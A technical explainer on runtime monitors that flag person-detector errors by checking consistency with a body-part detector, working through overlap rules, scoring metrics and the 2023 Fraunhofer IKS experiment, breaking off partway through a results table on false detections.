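# Part-based consistency checks between whole-object and object-part detectors for detecting perception errors

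## Object detectors, their errors and runtime monitors

Object detection means finding every object of a given kind in an image and marking its position, usually with a rectangular box. Person detectors sometimes miss someone whose head or legs are plainly visible. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) includes several photographs in which the person detector missed a person but a second detector, for body parts, found some of that person's parts.

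A part-based consistency check compares the results of two detectors on the same image. The whole-object detector draws boxes around complete objects, such as people or cars, and the part detector draws boxes around parts, such as heads, hands or wheels. The check raises an alarm when a part lies in no detected object (an unmatched part), which suggests a missed object, or when a detected object contains no part (an unsupported detection), which suggests a false detection.

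### Boxes, scores and two kinds of error

A detector's raw output can contain thousands of boxes for one image, many of which overlap almost completely, according to *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). Each box has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box in each group of near-duplicates and deletes the rest. A confidence threshold removes boxes that score below it.

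Raising that threshold removes false boxes around shadows and posters, but it also loses real people to whom the detector gave a low score. Schwaiger and colleagues chose the threshold that gives the best F1 score, which balances the share of reported boxes that are right against the share of real people found. An operator who fears missed people more than needless braking would set it lower.

Researchers check a detector's box against ground truth, the boxes that human annotators drew around the real objects. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the annotator's box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 square pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the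 IoU is 0.6. *VISLIX* (2025), which describes a tool for finding weaknesses in vision models, gives 0.5 as the typical threshold for a correct detection, so this box would count as correct.

If the detector's box is shifted 20 pixels to the right instead of 10, the shared area falls to 2,000, the joint area rises to 6,000, and the IoU is 0.33. The scoring then records two errors for one badly placed box. The pedestrian counts as a missed object (a false negative) because no reported box matches them well enough, and the box counts as a false detection (a false positive) because it matches no real object. Some of the people counted as missed in published results were roughly located by the detector.

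Studies also differ slightly in how they count false detections. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), an analysis of pedestrian detectors, counts a second box on an already matched pedestrian as a false detection. Under Schwaiger and colleagues' definitions, any box that overlaps a real person enough is correct, even if it is a duplicate. Counts of false detections from different papers are therefore not quite comparable. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) makes reducing missed pedestrians the main safety goal of training and sorts the misses by how the person was hidden from view.

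IoU works poorly for matching parts to objects. A 20-by-20-pixel head box entirely inside the pedestrian's box has an IoU of only 0.1 with it, so part checks use a different measure of overlap.

### Why a monitor has to work indirectly

This counting requires ground truth, which a train or car in service does not have. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, list four ways in which a detector's output can be wrong: a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class (a pedestrian reported as a car) and a wrong size. They contrast perception with ordinary runtime verification, where a checking program can often read the system's true state and test it against a rule. In perception the true state is unknown, so there is no list of the pedestrians actually on the road to compare with the detector's list.

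Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) stress in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* that a robot may meet conditions absent from both its training and test data, so its test score can be a bad guide to its performance in use. Even if the score carried over perfectly, it would be an average and would not show in which frame the detector missed a child.

The detector's own confidence is an unreliable guide to its errors. Cheng and colleagues tested image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture. They trained networks to read handwritten digits, then fed them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the network gave some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1. That figure does not carry over to object detectors, but *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists overconfidence among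 the general problems of neural networks in safety-critical systems. When a detector misses an object, there is also no reported box whose confidence could be checked.

A runtime monitor is a component that assesses whether a model's output can be trusted during operation, when the correct answers are not available. It has to rely on signs that tend to accompany errors, which Cheng and colleagues group into redundancy, domain knowledge, consistency over time and the network's internal activity.

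Redundancy means having a second source for the same fact. Ferreira and colleagues describe a system that compares the detections from two cameras with similar views and treats a mismatch as a possible missed object. Domain knowledge supplies rules that a correct output must obey, such as the laws of motion. Monitors can also check consistency over time. Real pedestrians do not repeatedly vanish and reappear between frames, so a video monitor can flag a detected object that does. One technique for monitoring the network's internal activity stores the patterns of active and inactive neurons that the training images produced in a layer, and raises a warning when a new image produces a pattern outside that set.

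Monitors that compare frames react with a delay. Cheng and colleagues consider a car whose perception runs at 10 frames per second, and note that the car keeps moving between the first missed frame and the monitor's reaction. If the monitor needs three frames, a car at 50 km/h travels about four metres in that time. An object that the detector misses in every frame is a worse problem, because the output is consistent and comparing frames doesn't reveal the error.

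A part check can work on a single frame. It combines redundancy from a second set of detections with the domain knowledge that people have heads, torsos and limbs, and that heads are attached to bodies. The redundancy is weak because both detectors use the same image, so darkness or blur affects both. Existing surveys disagree on how to classify such a check. Rahman and colleagues have a category for inconsistencies between the outputs of different models, which seems to fit. Schwaiger and colleagues, somewhat oddly, place their own check under methods that use past experience or contextual information.

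Part detectors may help reveal errors made by whole-object detectors. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter clothes. A face detector might work better there, since coats change the outline of the body but leave the face much the same. They present this as a promising idea, not a tested monitor. They also warn that methods built on domain knowledge need a new design for each application and seem to produce more false alarms than others. They are cautious about the whole field because several monitoring methods that had good results in their original papers did poorly in a later comparison.

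### Measuring a monitor

A monitor can also make errors, but the usual terms are confusing here because a monitor that looks for missed people scores a true positive when the detector has produced a false negative. It is clearer to call an alarm with no real error behind it a false alarm, and a real error that raises no alarm a missed alarm. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that point to a real error. Alarm recall is the share of real errors that raise an alarm.

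Suppose the detector misses at least one person in 100 of 1,000 images. The monitor raises an alarm on 80 images, and 60 of them contain such a miss. Its alarm precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its alarm recall is 60/100, or 60%. There are 20 false alarms and 40 missed alarms, and the monitor correctly raises no alarm on the remaining 880 images.

One could also report accuracy, the share of images that the monitor judged correctly, which is 94% here. But a monitor that never raised an alarm would reach 90% on the same images. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend a measure that is harder to fool in this way. With TP for correct alarms, TN for correct silences, FP for false alarms and FN for missed alarms, it reads:

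MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN)]

The MCC is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the monitor's predictions and the actual outcomes. It ranges from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to +1, when every prediction is right, and a monitor that guessed by tossing a coin would average 0. The monitor in the example scores about 0.64. The formula gives 0/0 for the monitor that never raises an alarm, and Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is the sensible value to use instead.

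Schwaiger and colleagues used the MCC as their main measure for alarms about whole images because their monitor answers only yes or no, which rules out the common measures that need a graded score, and because images with errors are in the minority. Calculating the MCC requires the number of true negatives, the cases where the monitor correctly raises no alarm. These can be counted for whole images but not for locations within an image, because nobody can count all the spots where no person stood and no alarm went off. A monitor that points to individual errors therefore needs a different measure.

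The MCC also depends on how often the detector makes errors. In the example, the monitor had 60% alarm recall and raised a false alarm on about 2% of the error-free images. If those rates stay the same but a better detector misses someone in only 10 of 1,000 images, the monitor raises 6 correct alarms and about 22 false ones. Alarm precision drops from 75% to 21%, and the MCC from 0.64 to about 0.35. A monitor can thus look worse simply because the detector is better, which matters when comparing results across detectors and datasets.

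### Parts in earlier vision systems

Object detection used parts long before they served as a check. The idea of describing an object as a set of parts in a flexible arrangement goes back to Fischler and Elschlager in 1973. *Object Class Recognition by Unsupervised Scale-Invariant Learning*, by Fergus, Perona and Zisserman, extended an influential later version, the constellation model, in 2003. Their program picks out up to 30 striking regions in an image and considers different ways of assigning some of them to the model's parts, typically three to seven. An assignment may leave out a part, since it may be hidden. For each assignment, the program computes how probable the regions' appearance, positions and relative sizes would be if the object were present, and how probable they would be if the regions were only background. It adds up the evidence over all assignments and compares the ratio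 of the two probabilities with a threshold, usually to make a single decision about whether the object is present.

Deformable part models added a template for the whole object. In *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models* (Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, 2013), this template is a coarse "root" filter, and several finer filters cover smaller regions. Each part has an ideal position relative to the root, with a penalty that grows with the square of its displacement. A candidate's score is the sum of all filter responses, minus these penalties, plus a constant. The parts need not be heads or legs, because the training images had boxes around whole objects only and the program itself placed eight parts on the regions where the root filter was strongest.

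The system's success may not have been due to its flexible parts. *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?* (Divvala, Efros and Hebert, 2012) describes a version with more templates per object class and training examples grouped by appearance. This version performed almost as well as the original even when its parts could not move.

The closest predecessor of the consistency check, *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014), models animals with one template for the whole body and others for named parts (the head, torso and legs). Each template can be switched off, in which case its appearance and position add nothing to the score. The program searches for the combination of positions, sizes and switch settings with the highest total. For a curled-up cat, it can switch off the whole-body template and estimate the animal's box from the parts, while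 for a small, blurred animal it can switch off the part templates and use the overall shape.

On six animal classes, this gave a mean average precision (a standard summary of detection quality) of 41.4, against 37.3 for the best earlier system compared. A version without the whole-body template scored 27.3, at least five points below either full version, so the two kinds of evidence complemented each other. Parts still helped after neural networks became the dominant approach. *Learning Semantic Part-Based Models from Google Images* (2016) reports gains of 2–3% from adding them to R-CNN, a strong neural detector of the time.

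All these systems merge the evidence into one answer. The model of Chen and colleagues can detect an object with "parts on, whole body off" or "whole body on, parts off", and the final box and score do not distinguish the two. A consistency check treats both patterns as grounds for an alarm. Schwaiger and colleagues therefore keep the part detections separate from the person detector's output, and their stated aim is a more reliable system made of separate components rather than a better detector. Unlike a merged model, a consistency check gives no final answer when the detectors disagree, so something further must resolve the alarm. Schwaiger and colleagues suggest a second analysis of the image or having a human take control.

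## How the overlap rule works and what a disagreement means

The check of Schwaiger and colleagues begins with the boxes that passed the confidence thresholds, in one list of people and one of body parts. The part detector distinguishes eight kinds of part: head, torso, hand, foot, upper arm, lower arm, upper leg and lower leg. It doesn't tell left from right. For every pair of a part and a person, the program calculates how much of the part's box lies inside the person's box:

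overlap = area shared by the two boxes / area of the part's box

A head inside a person's box has an overlap of 1, however small the head is compared with the body. Researchers who match parts to bodies for other purposes use the same measure under different names. *BPJDet* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) calls it inner IoU, and *Relational Learning for Joint Head and Human Detection* (Chi, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls it intersection over head.

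### The two decision procedures

The rule has two thresholds, both between 0 and 1. The threshold α_FN is for finding missed people (false negatives) and α_FP is for finding false detections (false positives).

- A part is unmatched if its overlap with every person box is below α_FN.
- A person box is unsupported if every part's overlap with it is below α_FP.

For each image, the procedure checks whether the person detector missed anyone and whether it reported anyone who isn't there. A single unmatched part anywhere in the image switches on the missed-person alarm, and a single unsupported box switches on the false-detection alarm. If the part detector finds nothing, every person box is unsupported, and if the person detector finds nothing, every detected part is unmatched. If both find nothing, neither alarm goes off.

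The per-object procedure applies the same tests but also records where the disagreements are. It first lists each person box with enough support as a confirmed person and the rest as suspected false detections. It then lists each unmatched part as a suspected missed person. Because these last entries are part boxes, they show where a hand or a head is but not how far the person extends, and one missed person with a visible head, torso and leg can produce three entries.

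Schwaiger and colleagues score the per-object procedure by comparing its lists with the annotators' boxes. A missed person counts as found if at least one unmatched part lies in that person's annotated box, with an overlap of at least α_FN. An unmatched part that lies in no annotated person's box is a ghost part. Successes are counted per person and failures per part, so three unmatched parts on one missed person make one success, while three ghost parts on a coat rack make three failures. This makes the monitor look slightly worse than it would if failures were also counted per person.

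Raising either threshold makes matching stricter and produces more alarms. Schwaiger and colleagues chose the values that gave the highest MCC but don't report them. Zhou and colleagues explain that a threshold of 1 would work if boxes were perfect, because every part would lie completely inside its body's box, but real detectors draw boxes a little too large or too small. They add that a very low threshold pairs parts with bodies they merely touch. They tried values from 0.4 to 0.8 for matching hands to bodies and settled on 0.6, while Chi and colleagues used 0.7 for heads.

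### A worked example

Suppose that the detectors report four boxes, each given by its left, top, right and bottom edges in pixels, with the vertical coordinate increasing downwards:

- person A: (100, 100, 200, 400)
- person B: (400, 100, 480, 300)
- a head: (130, 100, 170, 150)
- a leg: (190, 300, 230, 400)

The head measures 40 by 50 pixels and lies completely inside A. Its overlap with A is 1, so it is matched and supports A at any threshold. The leg measures 40 by 100 pixels, but only the 10-by-100 strip between 190 and 200 lies inside A, so its overlap is 1,000 / 4,000 = 0.25. The leg is unmatched and triggers the missed-person alarm if α_FN is 0.5, but not if α_FN is 0.2. No part touches B, so B is unsupported and triggers the false-detection alarm at any threshold.

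The two thresholds can also differ. With α_FN at 0.5 and α_FP at 0.2, the leg would count as support for A even though it would be too far outside A to belong to it.

The leg's alarm is correct if the leg belongs to a second person standing behind A. But the leg may be A's own, stretched out to the side. The annotators' box might then be (100, 100, 230, 400), which has an IoU of 30,000/39,000, or 0.77, with the detector's box, so the detection counts as correct and nobody is missing. The per-image scoring records a false alarm, provided the detector missed nobody else in the image. The per-object scoring records nothing. The leg isn't a ghost part, because it lies inside an annotated person, and that person wasn't missed.

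If A's arms and legs reached even further, to a true box of (100, 100, 310, 400), the IoU would fall to 0.48. The scoring would then treat A as a missed person and count the same leg as a success. A per-object result therefore includes fewer ghost parts than there are unmatched parts that point to no missed person.

### Readings of a disagreement

The following table lists the main situations that can produce each kind of disagreement. The monitor only has the information in the first column.

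| Disagreement | Reading | What is in the image | Is the alarm right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched part | Missed object | A real person without a box | Yes |
| Unmatched part | Badly placed box | A real person whose box leaves out a limb or half the body | Only if the box is so far off that the person counts as missed |
| Unmatched part | Ghost part | A knee, a bag or a branch that the part detector took for a body part | No |
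| Unmatched part | Statue or poster | A head or torso that belongs to no living person | No, although the part detector recognised the shape |
| Unmatched part | Unlabelled person | A real person whom the annotators left out | Yes, but the scoring records a false alarm |
| Unsupported detection | False detection | A shadow or a traffic cone | Yes |
| Unsupported detection | Badly placed box | A real person whose visible parts lie outside the box | Yes, if the box is far enough off to count as false |
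| Unsupported detection | Statue or poster | A human figure that only the person detector reported | Yes |
| Unsupported detection | Occluded or distant object | A real person with no part visible or large enough to detect | No |
| Unsupported detection | Missed part | A real person with visible parts that the part detector failed to find | No |

Ghost parts are a known weakness of part detectors. Chi and colleagues report that head detectors tend to respond to elbows, hands and knees, because a head alone offers few features. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests how common such errors can be. They ran a joint body-and-head detector on CrowdHuman, a set of crowded photographs, with a low confidence threshold of 0.2, and then discarded every head without a detected body. For the smallest version of their model, the share of reported heads that were real rose from 69.7% to 81.1%, while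 the share of real heads found fell only from 83.5% to 81.7%.

These percentages mean that for every 100 real heads in the images, the step removed about 17 false heads and 2 real ones. A monitor that treated each removed head as a sign of a missed person would have been wrong about nine times out of ten. This is a harsh case because the low threshold let in many false heads. Raising the threshold to 0.5 increased the share of real heads among those reported to 90.6%, but reduced the share of real heads found to 74.2%. The rate of ghosts among unmatched parts under the settings of Schwaiger and colleagues has to come from their own experiment.

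Missing labels distort the scoring in the other direction. Chi and colleagues re-annotated Caltech-USA, a widely used pedestrian dataset filmed from a car in Los Angeles. Their labels for the test images include 1,123 people, up from 912. A detector trained on the earlier labels had a miss rate of 4.31% when tested on those labels and 16.52% on the new ones. Under the old labels, an alarm for one of the additional people would have counted as a mistake by the monitor.

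Whether the head of a statue counts as a ghost part depends partly on the dataset's labeling convention. In *CrowdHuman*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2018) gave human-like objects such as statues their own label and ignored them in the evaluation. In a dataset without such a label, a statue's head is a ghost part.

*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) describes a recognition system whose detector for bodies and faces sometimes reported people where there were traffic cones or robotic fixtures. To remove these false detections, the system kept a body only if a second whole-body detector also found it. It didn't require a face, a test that a person who has turned away would fail.

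### Why an unmatched part is the stronger sign

The rule assumes that every part belongs to a whole object and that every whole object shows a part. The first assumption is almost always true of the physical world. Where there is a living person's head, there is a person, and a correct list of people must include them. The second is often false, because a person can be behind a car, wrapped in a blanket or 200 metres away. Even a perfect part detector would therefore leave some real people without a supporting part detection.

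The same asymmetry appears in the design of networks that link parts to bodies. Zhou and colleagues trained their network to predict, from each body, where its parts are. In *PBADet*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network to predict, from each part, the centre of its body. They argue that a body's link to a part becomes meaningless when the part is hidden, whereas every visible part has exactly one body.

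Label counts show how often parts are missing. According to dataset statistics reported by Zhou and colleagues, annotators of COCOHumanParts marked heads, faces, hands and feet wherever they were visible. For 268,030 people, they marked 232,392 heads (about 87%) but only 160,102 faces (about 60%). They also marked 204,827 hands and 162,099 feet, or about 38% and 30% of the total if every person had two of each visible. A rule that required a particular part, such as a face, would cast doubt on a large share of correct detections, which is a good reason for the overlap rule to accept any of the eight parts as support.

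Heads are also often visible when the person detector has trouble. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* compared detection of pedestrians with a given joint hidden and with it visible. The difference was largest for joints in the lower body, averaging 21.1 percentage points, and only 4.7 points for an eye, ear or nose. The typical hard case is a pedestrian behind a parked car, with only the head and upper body showing. *Head Anchor Enhanced Detection and Association for Crowded Pedestrian Tracking* (2025) also relies on heads because other people block them less often than bodies.

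The stronger rule still depends on the part being real, and developers disagree on how far to trust a lone head. In *DynamicTrack*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2024) follow people through crowded video and divide the detections in each frame into heads with bodies, bodies without heads, and heads without bodies. They use a lone head to keep following a person they are already tracking, which helps when other people hide the body. They never start a new track from a lone head, because they expect this to add too much noise. That is sensible for tracking, but a safety monitor with the same policy would ignore a person whose body the detector had never found.

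### People inside a neighbour's box

The overlap rule checks only whether a part lies in *some* person's box, not whose part it is, so in crowds it can fail to flag a missed person. In an extended version of the example, a third person, C, stands just behind A. C's true box is (125, 105, 215, 400) and C's head is at (170, 105, 200, 145). The person detector reports only A and B. The part detector finds C's head, but the rule counts it as matched because it lies completely inside A's box, so there is no alarm.

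Non-maximum suppression makes this situation more likely. The boxes of A and C have an IoU of 0.64. If the limit for duplicates is 0.6, the value that Zhou and colleagues use for bodies, the program deletes the lower-scoring box as a duplicate even if the detector found both people. The people whose boxes are most likely to be deleted are thus the ones whose parts are most likely to fall inside someone else's box. *V2F-Net* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reduces such deletions by first detecting only the visible region of each person. It removes duplicates among these smaller boxes, which overlap less, and then estimates the full bodies.

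The risk depends heavily on the scene. Shao and colleagues counted pairs of people whose boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5 and found 0.02 per image in COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs, 0.32 in the street scenes of CityPersons and 2.4 in CrowdHuman. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) report in *CrowdPose* that no two people overlap in 67% of the COCO images with people. Their "Crowd Index" comes close to measuring the danger of masking. For each person's box, they divide the number of other people's joints inside it by the number of the person's own joints, then average over the image. Schwaiger and colleagues tested their monitor on COCO and on PASCAL VOC, another general collection, so their results are a poor guide to how it would perform on a crowded station platform.

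The overlap rule doesn't check whose part is inside a box, which also weakens the search for false detections. One hand is enough to support a whole box. A hand of 15 by 15 pixels covers less than 1% of A's box, and it might belong to the person next to A. A badly placed box usually still contains some part of the person it was meant for, so it passes the test even when its IoU is low enough to make it a false detection. The test is therefore mainly useful for false boxes that are away from any real person, like one around a shadow. A box around a statue also passes if both detectors mistake the statue for a person.

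Finally, the rule has nothing to compare when both detectors overlook the same person, for example in the dark.

### Assigning each part to one body

A person has only one head. If A's box contains two heads and no other person box covers either of them, somebody is missing from the list of detected people. The overlap rule does not catch this because it lets any number of parts share a box.

Work on pose estimation, which locates the joints of each person in an image, offers a stricter way of matching. Li and colleagues give each person at most one joint of each type and each joint at most one person. Applied to heads, let d_ij be 1 if the program assigns head j to person i and 0 otherwise, and let w_ij be a weight for how well the two fit. The program then looks for the assignment that maximises

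Σ w_ij × d_ij

under the conditions that the sum of d_ij over all heads is at most 1 for each person, and the sum over all persons is at most 1 for each head. For a consistency check, w_ij could simply be 1, with only those pairs allowed whose overlap reaches the threshold. The number of heads left over is then the smallest number of people that the person detector must have missed, provided that all the heads are real and the boxes well placed.

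In the example, A can be matched with only one of the two heads inside its box. The other head doesn't touch B, so it stays unmatched and triggers an alarm, which the overlap rule failed to do. Comparing totals for the whole image would not have worked, because there are two heads and two person boxes. B, which may be a shadow, would have made up for the absence of C in the count.

Li and colleagues solve the assignment for all people at once. Suppose one head lies in the boxes of both A and a neighbour D, while a second head lies only in A. If the program gives the first head to A before considering the second, the second head is left over even though D is free, which causes a false alarm. Solving for everyone together gives the first head to D and the second to A. Standard algorithms find this solution quickly because each box overlaps with only a few others. In the annotations that Li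 and colleagues examined, a box covered at most four people. Their program also deletes any person box left without joints, treating it as a false detection.

Position alone is a weak basis for deciding which person a part belongs to. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a detector misses a body, matching by position will probably give its parts to whichever person box they fall in, "even if the error is quite obvious". In their comparison of methods that start from the same detected hands, matching by box overlap linked 74.5% of the correctly detected hands to the right body, while a network trained to associate hands with bodies linked 83.4%. Zhao and colleagues matched heads to bodies in crowds and found that the rate of mismatched pairs was about 14 percentage points higher with one-to-one matching by position than with learned matching. Part of that gap may come from their use of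 ordinary IoU for the comparison, which favours the smaller of two bodies around a head.

The method of Gao and colleagues predicts, for each part, the centre of the body it belongs to, then matches the part to the nearest detected body that encloses it and is still free. They expect this to work for wheels and cars without modification. The predicted centre could serve as an additional warning. If the centre predicted for a head is an empty spot 100 pixels from the centre of the surrounding box, the head probably belongs to someone else. This would help little with C, whose centre is only about 20 pixels from A's, so that case depends on the head count.

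Chi and colleagues use heads without a matching body to correct the detector's output. A small network estimates whether a head and a body belong to the same person. If a head fits none of the remaining bodies, the program searches the boxes that non-maximum suppression deleted. It restores a body if it finds a convincing match and otherwise deletes the head as false. This modestly reduced the miss rate for people on CrowdHuman, averaged over several settings, from 47.0% to 46.5%. A monitor could use the search to explain an alarm, since a matching deleted box makes a missed person much more likely. Deleting unmatched heads would be dangerous in a monitor, because the head may be the only sign of someone for whom the detector never proposed a box.

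These methods still make many errors in dense crowds. On CrowdHuman, the best version from Zhou and colleagues missed about half of the true body-face pairs, averaged over settings that allow at most one false detection per image. This includes pairs where the network did not detect the face or the body at all. Some of the leftover parts in such a scene will therefore result from wrong pairings.

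Several cameras can make it easier to assign each hand to the right person. *TouchMap-OR* (2026) describes a system that maps which surfaces people touch. The system reconstructs hands and bodies in three dimensions and allows each person at most one left hand and one right hand. It compares each hand with the wrists, elbows and shoulders of nearby people, and leaves a hand unassigned if it is too far from everyone. Two people who overlap in one camera's image can be a metre apart in three dimensions, so a hand is less likely to be assigned to the wrong person.

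With a single camera, one-to-one assignment works best for heads and torsos. A person can have two hands, and often only one is visible, so a stranger's hand can be assigned as the second without conflict. The same error can occur with heads. If an umbrella hides one person's head, a stranger's head can be assigned to that person, leaving no part unmatched.

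## The person and body-part experiment of 2023

Schwaiger and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on how often these problems arise with real detectors, and presented it at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in 2023. Most of the group worked at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (Fraunhofer IKS) in Munich. They had autonomous cars and rail vehicles in mind, but they tested on everyday photographs.

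### Three set-ups

The experiment compared three set-ups:

- Two person detectors, which the group trained separately. The second one's person boxes take the place of the part boxes in the overlap rule. The authors call this the baseline.
- A person detector with a separate part detector ("MultiDet"). The person detector is the same one as in the baseline, so both monitors have exactly the same errors to find.
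- A joint detector ("SingleDet"), a single network that reports both people and parts.

The baseline is a sensible control because any second detector will find some people that the first one missed. Labeling body parts is only worth the effort if a part detector finds more of them than the baseline does.

Schwaiger and colleagues built each set-up with three detector architectures. FCOS (2019) and YOLOX-S (2021) predict boxes in a single pass, while Cascade R-CNN (2018) first proposes regions and then refines the boxes in stages. For training, they used DensePose, a set of COCO photographs with outlines of people's body parts. They turned the outlines into boxes and merged left and right limbs to get the eight part classes. They discarded images in which only some of the people had part labels, presumably so that the detectors would not learn to treat unlabelled heads and arms as background.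 That left 13,483 images for training and 2,215 for validation.

The test sets were 11,691 images from COCO's validation data and 2,971 from Pascal VOC, which was not used in training. The test included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 2,247 square pixels (roughly 30 by 75), because the training data contained no smaller examples.

### Alarms for missed people

The person detectors missed at least one person in 26% to 35% of the test images, depending on the architecture and dataset. The table lists alarm recall, alarm precision and MCC, in that order, for detecting images with a missed person.

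| Test images | Architecture | Second person detector | Separate part detector | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | FCOS | 0.10 / 0.87 / 0.22 | 0.44 / 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.85 / 0.55 |
| COCO | YOLOX | 0.20 / 0.85 / 0.34 | 0.40 / 0.85 / 0.49 | 0.45 / 0.84 / 0.53 |
| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | 0.03 / 0.87 / 0.13 | 0.42 / 0.79 / 0.45 | 0.52 / 0.81 / 0.53 |
| Pascal VOC | FCOS | 0.18 / 0.67 / 0.22 | 0.43 / 0.74 / 0.41 | 0.49 / 0.79 / 0.49 |
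| Pascal VOC | YOLOX | 0.23 / 0.79 / 0.34 | 0.33 / 0.78 / 0.41 | 0.45 / 0.77 / 0.49 |
| Pascal VOC | Cascade R-CNN | 0.06 / 0.77 / 0.15 | 0.38 / 0.71 / 0.37 | 0.49 / 0.75 / 0.46 |

The part detector achieved a higher MCC than a second person detector in every row of the results table, usually by a wide margin. With FCOS on COCO, the person detector missed at least one person in 3,885 images. The second person detector led to a correct alarm on 373 of these images, and the separate part detector led to one on 1,698. The part detector also led to more false alarms, 495 compared with 55. Its alarms were correct 77% of the time, whereas random alarms would have been correct about 33% of the time, the share of images with a miss.

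The same row also shows the part-based monitor's main weakness, which is that it raised no alarm on 2,187 images with a missed person. Across all the tests, it failed to react to 56% to 67% of such images with a separate part detector and 48% to 55% with a joint one. These figures slightly understate the problem, because the per-image scoring doesn't check what caused an alarm. If the detector misses a child but the alarm comes from a body part falsely detected on a coat rack, the alarm still counts as correct.

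Schwaiger and colleagues don't investigate why the second person detector did so badly. One likely reason is that two networks with the same design and training images tend to miss the same people. Another is the choice of confidence threshold. With Cascade R-CNN, the second person detector produced only 152 alarms on 11,691 COCO images, 132 of them correct. A monitor with 87% precision and 3% recall is probably set far too cautiously, and a lower threshold would have produced more alarms. They gave each detector the threshold with its best F1 score and report no other setting, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain against a better-tuned baseline.

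The joint detector did better than separate detectors in all six comparisons. These comparisons are slightly different in kind because the joint network is also a different person detector with its own errors, but it missed people in almost the same number of images (3,834 instead of 3,885 with FCOS on COCO), so the monitors had a similar task. The result is convenient for systems with little computing power, which then need to run only one network. It is also a bit surprising, because one would expect a network to overlook the heads and limbs of the people it overlooks. For missed people, this effect was evidently too weak to cancel the benefits of joint training.

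### What "factors of up to 9" means

According to the paper's abstract, body parts can "reduce the number of missed human detections by factors of up to 9". This figure comes from the per-object test and does not mean that eight out of nine missed people were no longer missed.

In that test, Schwaiger and colleagues calculate a "balance" by subtracting the number of ghost parts from the number of missed people that the monitor found. They consider a monitor useful for finding missed people only if its balance is positive. The table shows the calculation for each set-up.

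| Test images | Architecture | Second person detector | Separate part detector | Joint detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | FCOS | 320 − 42 = 278 | 2,352 − 620 = 1,732 | 2,487 − 698 = 1,789 |
| COCO | YOLOX | 574 − 81 = 493 | 1,538 − 315 = 1,223 | 1,721 − 351 = 1,370 |
| COCO | Cascade R-CNN | 138 − 19 = 119 | 1,768 − 689 = 1,079 | 2,477 − 833 = 1,644 |
| Pascal VOC | FCOS | 97 − 17 = 80 | 621 − 250 = 371 | 685 − 288 = 397 |
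| Pascal VOC | YOLOX | 139 − 35 = 104 | 370 − 171 = 199 | 413 − 139 = 274 |
| Pascal VOC | Cascade R-CNN | 41 − 14 = 27 | 384 − 253 = 131 | 583 − 283 = 300 |

The factor of 9 is the ratio of two balances for Cascade R-CNN on COCO, 1,079 to 119. The ratio is this large mainly because the second person detector found so few people in that case. With YOLOX, the most accurate of the three architectures, the ratio is 2.5 on COCO and 1.9 on Pascal VOC.

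The number of missed people did not fall between these two set-ups, because the person detector is the same in both. A more generous count would treat every person the monitor found as no longer missed. Cascade R-CNN missed somebody in 3,903 COCO images, so it missed at least 3,903 people. Subtracting the 138 found with the second person detector leaves at least 3,765, and subtracting the 1,768 found with the part detector leaves at least 2,135, a reduction by a factor of about 1.8. Some images almost certainly contained more than one missed person, which would make the true factor lower.

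A more useful figure would be alarm recall per person, the share of all missed people that the monitor found. It can't be calculated from the published tables, which omit the total number of missed people. The image counts give an upper limit, since each image with a miss contains at least one missed person. Depending on the test, this limit is about 38% to 61% with a separate part detector and about 54% to 66% with a joint detector.

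The balance also grows with the size of the test set and the number of errors the person detector makes, so balances from COCO and Pascal VOC can't be compared. It gives a missed person and a ghost part the same weight, although few operators would consider an overlooked pedestrian and a needless alarm equally bad.

For every ghost part, the part-based monitors found between 1.5 and 4.9 missed people. This is much better than one might expect from Zhou and colleagues' CrowdHuman experiment, probably because this experiment used stricter confidence thresholds and less crowded images.

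Some of the ghost parts probably belong to real people whom the annotators overlooked. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports a careful review of 600 images from each dataset. The original labels left out 18.6% of the objects in the Pascal VOC sample and 13.1% in the COCO sample. These rates cover all kinds of objects, and small ones are easier to overlook, so the rate for the fairly large people in the 2023 test may be lower. With every architecture, the separate part detectors produced more ghost parts per person found on Pascal VOC than on COCO, which is consistent with the difference in missing labels, though an unfamiliar dataset could have the same effect. Adding a missing label can both remove a failure and add a success. If 100 of Cascade R-CNN's 689 ghost parts on COCO belonged to 100 different unlabelled people, the balance would rise by 200, from 1,079 to 1,279.

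### False detections

The monitor was far less successful with false detections. Here the balance is the number of false detections the monitor flagged minus the number of correct detections it flagged by mistake. Schwaiger and colleagues reason that a system might discard flagged boxes, and a negative balance would then mean the monitor does more harm than good.

| Test images | Architecture | Second person detector | Separate part detector | Joint detector |
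|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | FCOS | 319 − 447 = −128 | 309 − 138 = 171 | 48 − 46 = 2 |
| COCO | YOLOX | 81 − 170 = −89 | 146 − 102 = 44 | 8 − 16 = −8 |
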